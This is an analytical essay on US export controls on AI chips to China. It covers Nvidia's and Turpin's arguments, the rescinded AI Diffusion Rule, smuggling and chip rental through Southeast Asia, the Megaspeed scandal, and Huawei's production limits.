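Turpin cites Intel, once the world's leading chipmaker, as a warning. By his account, Intel spent nearly $60 billion on dividends and buybacks between 2017 and 2020 while R&D stood still. He blames Bob Swan, a finance specialist who became chief financial officer in 2016 and later chief executive. He also says that in 2017 and 2018 Intel lobbied Washington to loosen controls on chips and chipmaking tools, arguing that China would become addicted to its technology. Intel lost its lead in manufacturing, and in 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act to subsidise chip production in the United States.

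If anything, Turpin's total is too low. Intel's accounts show about $64 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for buybacks, and R&D did stay between $13 billion and $14 billion a year. Turpin also accuses Intel of failing to invest in its factories, but its capital spending rose from under $12 billion in 2017 to over $16 billion in 2019. Intel's manufacturing trouble also began before Swan arrived. The company announced the first long delay to its 10-nanometre chips in 2015.

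Nvidia differs from Intel because its research spending has grown quickly and it leaves manufacturing to TSMC. Turpin said he was not predicting that Nvidia would decline as Intel had. He did not draw the more useful lesson from Intel's history, that selling to China did not protect its technological lead. Intel still got 29% of its revenue from Chinese customers in 2024, but it declined anyway. In September 2025, a month after Turpin's essay, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel.

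### Would China stay dependent?

Nvidia's post claimed that controls do not affect China and that they harm the United States. The buyback figures bear only on the second claim. They suggest that extra revenue from China would probably have gone to shareholders, which is a good answer to the idea that lost sales deprive American research of money. They also give some reason to doubt Nvidia's sincerity, but a self-interested argument can still be right. Turpin has commercial ties too, as an adviser to Palantir, but they don't obviously bias him against Nvidia, since Palantir and Nvidia announced a partnership in October 2025.

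The figures don't show what happens inside China, and some of the best evidence against Nvidia on that point comes from Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In December 2025 a manager at the Chinese cloud company SuperCloud told Reuters that leading Chinese models still relied on Nvidia for training, according to Tom's Hardware. These statements are hard to reconcile with Huang's claim that China already has all the computing capacity it needs.

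Buybacks are also irrelevant to Huang's argument about software. If Chinese developers leave CUDA for Huawei's tools, Nvidia may lose ground in other countries however much it spends on research. Turpin's essay barely addresses this, except to note that Intel had made the same promise that China would become addicted to American technology. His broader view, that Beijing will pursue self-reliance whatever Washington sells it, is a better reply. Rhodium Group had similar doubts after the H20 reversal, because keeping China hooked conflicts with Beijing's aim to end its dependence on the United States.

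The H200 tested this within days. David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI policy, had backed the sales as a way to challenge Huawei in its home market. By 12 December 2025 he was saying that China had worked out the strategy and was rejecting the chip, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Wang and Delach, in *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, describe a debate among Chinese commentators over whether companies should buy H200s to speed up their work or hold out for independence.

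Beijing's reluctance suggests Huang is right that Nvidia's chips threaten Huawei's growth, because Beijing would otherwise have little reason to keep them out. But he cannot count on Nvidia's sales to hold Huawei back. Even if Washington permits the sales, Beijing decides how many Chinese developers get to use the chips, and it can restrict them again once Huawei can supply enough of its own.

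## What about third countries, smuggling and Huawei's own chips?

Turpin predicted in 2023 that the United States would probably keep China from catching up in advanced chips in the near to medium term. So far he has been right, since Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But Chinese companies have obtained many Nvidia chips through third countries, or rented them there, and his views on that are harder to establish. His newsletter may well have covered the AI Diffusion Rule, the policy of exporting American AI technology and the Nvidia scandal of November 2026, but no statement of his position on any of them is readily available.

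### The AI Diffusion Rule

In 2023, Turpin welcomed controls by allies that make advanced chips or the machines used to produce them. The AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, dealt with countries that buy chips.

BIS issued the rule in January 2025, days before Biden left office. Until then, exporters had needed licences for AI chips mainly when selling to China and other arms-embargoed countries, or to parts of the Middle East and Central Asia. BIS had added those regions in 2023, partly because it worried that buyers there would pass chips on to China. The new rule extended licensing to the whole world. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, it had three tiers: 19 low-risk destinations, 25 embargoed ones including China, and a middle tier of all other countries. India, Poland, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates were in the middle tier.

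Each middle-tier country could import roughly 50,000 H100s' worth of computing power between 2025 and 2027, enough for five clusters of 10,000 chips. Small orders did not count towards this cap, and a company could go well above it if BIS approved its security in advance. A big American cloud company with this approval could build data centres in many countries, but it had to keep at least three-quarters of its AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

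The caps would have left fewer chips for smugglers to divert and for Chinese companies to rent. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the rule and a companion measure on chip factories as a systematic attempt to close off China's access to advanced computing.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply. According to the law firm O'Melveny, BIS cited industry concerns that the limits suppressed innovation, kept American companies out of foreign markets and damaged relations with countries in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe. Trump was visiting the Gulf that week, where governments wanted to buy very large numbers of chips.

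BIS issued guidance the same day, summarised in Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). BIS told exporters how to avoid selling to companies that would divert chips to China. It also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American rules, because their makers had probably used American technology without a licence.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, called repeal a reasonable short-term response to pressure from American companies, but warned that officials might find they had "moved, rather than solved" the problems behind the rule. It expected new controls on countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, which had become smuggling hotspots. BIS did not introduce its rule on Malaysia until November 2026, a year and a half later. Gregory Allen had complained about this kind of delay in ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo*, saying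 that Chinese buyers constantly look for loopholes while Washington updates its controls about once a year.

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of the full stack of American AI technology. Groups of companies would offer foreign buyers chips, servers, cloud services, models and applications together, and government lenders could help with the financing. The aim was to get other countries to build on American technology before they built on China's. Turpin published his essay on technology stacks the following month, but he was writing about what a country can make for itself, so the shared term isn't evidence that he supported the programme.

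The export policy makes enforcement more important. If American companies put many more chips in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, the US government has to know who is using them.

### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Turpin's 2022 remark to Politico about undetectable shipments to Russia was about weapons chips, which are often small and cheap. AI servers ought to be easier to track. Huang made this point in May 2025, when he said there was no evidence of Nvidia chips being diverted to China and that the hardware was too large to smuggle easily, according to Fortune. Nvidia's flagship systems at the time contained up to 72 graphics processing units.

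But smugglers don't have to hide servers, because a company in Malaysia can import them openly and then send them on to China. American prosecutors have alleged several schemes like this, through Singapore, Malaysia and Hong Kong. The largest case, described in The Wire China's *The Case of Super Micro's Missing Nvidias* (2026), involves a senior executive at the California server maker Super Micro and allegedly illicit shipments worth $2.5 billion.

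Renting chips, unlike smuggling them, is generally legal. A Chinese company can pay to use Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet, and because the chips never enter China, nobody has exported them there. Under the May 2025 guidance, cloud companies might need a licence if they knew a customer was training a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but the guidance did not restrict ordinary commercial work. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can even build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

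Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip supply chain, estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. They base this on the firm's own data. For years, SemiAnalysis has counted more chips leaving the countries that make them than it can find in data centres outside China.

They also cite public trade figures. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times as much as those Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it shipped the server. If Taiwan ships a server to Malaysia and someone there sends it on to China, only China will record it as trade between Taiwan and China.

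Some of the gap comes from ordinary servers, which companies may sell freely to China and which fall under the same customs code. But Nanos and colleagues calculate that the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far too much for ordinary machines. The price rose sharply in 2026, and they estimate this trade at $11 billion or more for the year.

The trade figures are good evidence of large-scale smuggling, but they don't establish the total. At $400,000 each, $11 billion would buy about 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if each server holds eight. Those chips would draw perhaps 0.4 gigawatts, including cooling. Chips smuggled in earlier years and by other routes would have to account for the rest of the 1.5 gigawatts. Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source, but only paying subscribers can see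 their detailed figures. An estimate based on missing chips also depends on how well the firm has counted data centres elsewhere, since any chips it overlooks will seem to have gone to China.

### Megaspeed and the rule of November 2026

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company and a large Nvidia customer. In October 2025 The New York Times reported that American officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around the controls. Officials then discussed for months whether to restrict Megaspeed, but did not put it on the Entity List. When someone asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent why, he replied, "Commerce has the pen", according to Zhu (2026) in *America Wants to Stop China's AI*.

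Front companies, which worry Turpin, are one weakness of end-user controls. Another is that officials may not list a company even after they begin to suspect it. Curlee (2026), a former NSC official, asked why the president had watched for 18 months as advanced chips reached China through front companies.

The matter became a scandal in November 2026, after reports of a relationship between Huang and a former Megaspeed executive who was alleged to be a Chinese spy. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive but returned after 11 days. According to Curlee, Trump intervened to reinstate him.

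On 19 November BIS issued a rule requiring licences for AI chips going to data centres in Malaysia and four other countries. The rule revives part of the Diffusion Rule's approach by restricting countries that are not US adversaries on the ground that chips may leak from them. Unlike the Diffusion Rule, it has no worldwide system of caps, so Chinese buyers may look for data centres in countries it leaves out.

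Companies reacted quickly. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to a report in the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz cited by Nanos and colleagues. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there they could not deliver servers already on order. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold. If these reports are right, Chinese customers must have accounted for a good part of the region's data-centre boom. AEI's *The Biggest Casualty of the Nvidia Scandal Is China* (2026) suggests that China's technology companies now have the most to lose, and that their main question is whether Huang will still support their ambitions.

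Nvidia's leaders were due to answer questions from Congress after Thanksgiving. Tian (2026), in *Nvidia degrades U.S. national security as Chinese military snags its chips*, argued that the company had a serious security record to explain even without Megaspeed. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, put more of the blame on the government, accusing it of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes". The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let BIS control chip rentals as well as shipments. Without such a law, the government can restrict where data centres get their chips but has little say over who uses them.

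### Huawei and SMIC

Turpin did not say in 2023 what would count as catching up, or how long the medium term was. Huawei has improved its chips since then, but it is still far behind Nvidia in both quality and quantity. Epoch AI, a research institute, converts each company's output into the number of H100s that would have the same computing power on paper:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
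| AI chips in 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| 2026 output in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of the four-year-old H100. The gap is probably wider in practice than in the table, because Nvidia's software makes better use of its chips. Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. It plans to link up to 8,192 in one system, although distant chips have to share connections that can become congested.

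SMIC's factory capacity is not the most immediate limit on Huawei's chip production. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated in September 2025 that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers of advanced chips a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei would need at most 20,000 a month to make millions of Ascend processors. But SMIC cannot buy the best lithography machines, so it fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects that gap to last until at least 2030.

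Huawei's most severe shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy. In 2023, Turpin said Beijing was forcing the American company Micron's memory chips out of electronics made in China, and that South Korean companies were filling the gap for now but would eventually lose out to Chinese ones. Chinese companies have hardly begun to replace foreign suppliers of high-bandwidth memory. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026, only about 240,000 would use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Half would use slower memory, and most of the rest would depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled.

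Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before BIS restricted its sale in December 2024, and that stockpile should run out this year. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Some of Huawei's earlier progress also depended on foreign suppliers. TSMC reportedly made many of the processors in Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, even though Huawei had been cut off from TSMC since 2020.

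Huawei admits that it is short of capacity. In September 2026 it announced that the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, would arrive three quarters early, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). But SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026) reports that Huawei also cut the planned system from 15,488 chips to 4,096. Its rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said Huawei could not meet demand even in China and was in no position to expand abroad soon. So Bessent's fear that Huawei will set the standard in emerging markets looks premature.

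Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the NSC under Biden, reads such figures as a sign that the controls are working. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he dismissed Huang's claim that China was only "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. Smuggling complicates this reading but doesn't refute it. If Nanos and colleagues' figure of 1.5 gigawatts is right, the restricted Nvidia chips in China have more computing power than everything Huawei will make in 2026. That much electricity could run about a million H100s or a smaller number of newer, more efficient chips. The resulting computing power is a lot for China, but it is less than a tenth of what Nvidia will produce this year.

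Milton Mueller, director of the Internet Governance Project, agrees with Huang that the controls build up a rival by pushing Chinese companies towards local suppliers. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, he adds that Beijing is spending heavily on those suppliers, including through a $47 billion chip fund launched in May 2024. He also argues that controls on computing power can't work unless they spread to more and more of the digital economy. The controls have spread from chips to foreign data centres, and now perhaps to rental, which fits that description quite well.

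*High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* treats Beijing's decision in September 2025 to bar big technology companies from buying Nvidia chips as a sign of confidence in Chinese chips. It mentions DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which was trained on 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. But R1-Safe was a modified version of an existing DeepSeek model. According to Epoch AI, when DeepSeek tried to train its new R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers there to help, and it went back to Nvidia.

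The argument is most convincing on software, as it was when Huang made it. Epoch AI thinks feedback from Chinese AI companies could make Huawei competitive, but says the process is at an early stage and Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

The argument is weaker on sales. Huawei already has more customers than it can supply, so the extra demand from the controls cannot do much to raise its output now. For the same reason, Nvidia chips sold to China now would mostly add to the country's computing power instead of replacing Huawei's chips. This would change if memory became plentiful, because Huawei would then need customers to keep growing.

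That could happen towards the end of the decade. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory over Huawei's domestic supply to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. In an optimistic scenario for China, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is less than Nvidia will make in 2026 but at least 13 times Huawei's output this year.
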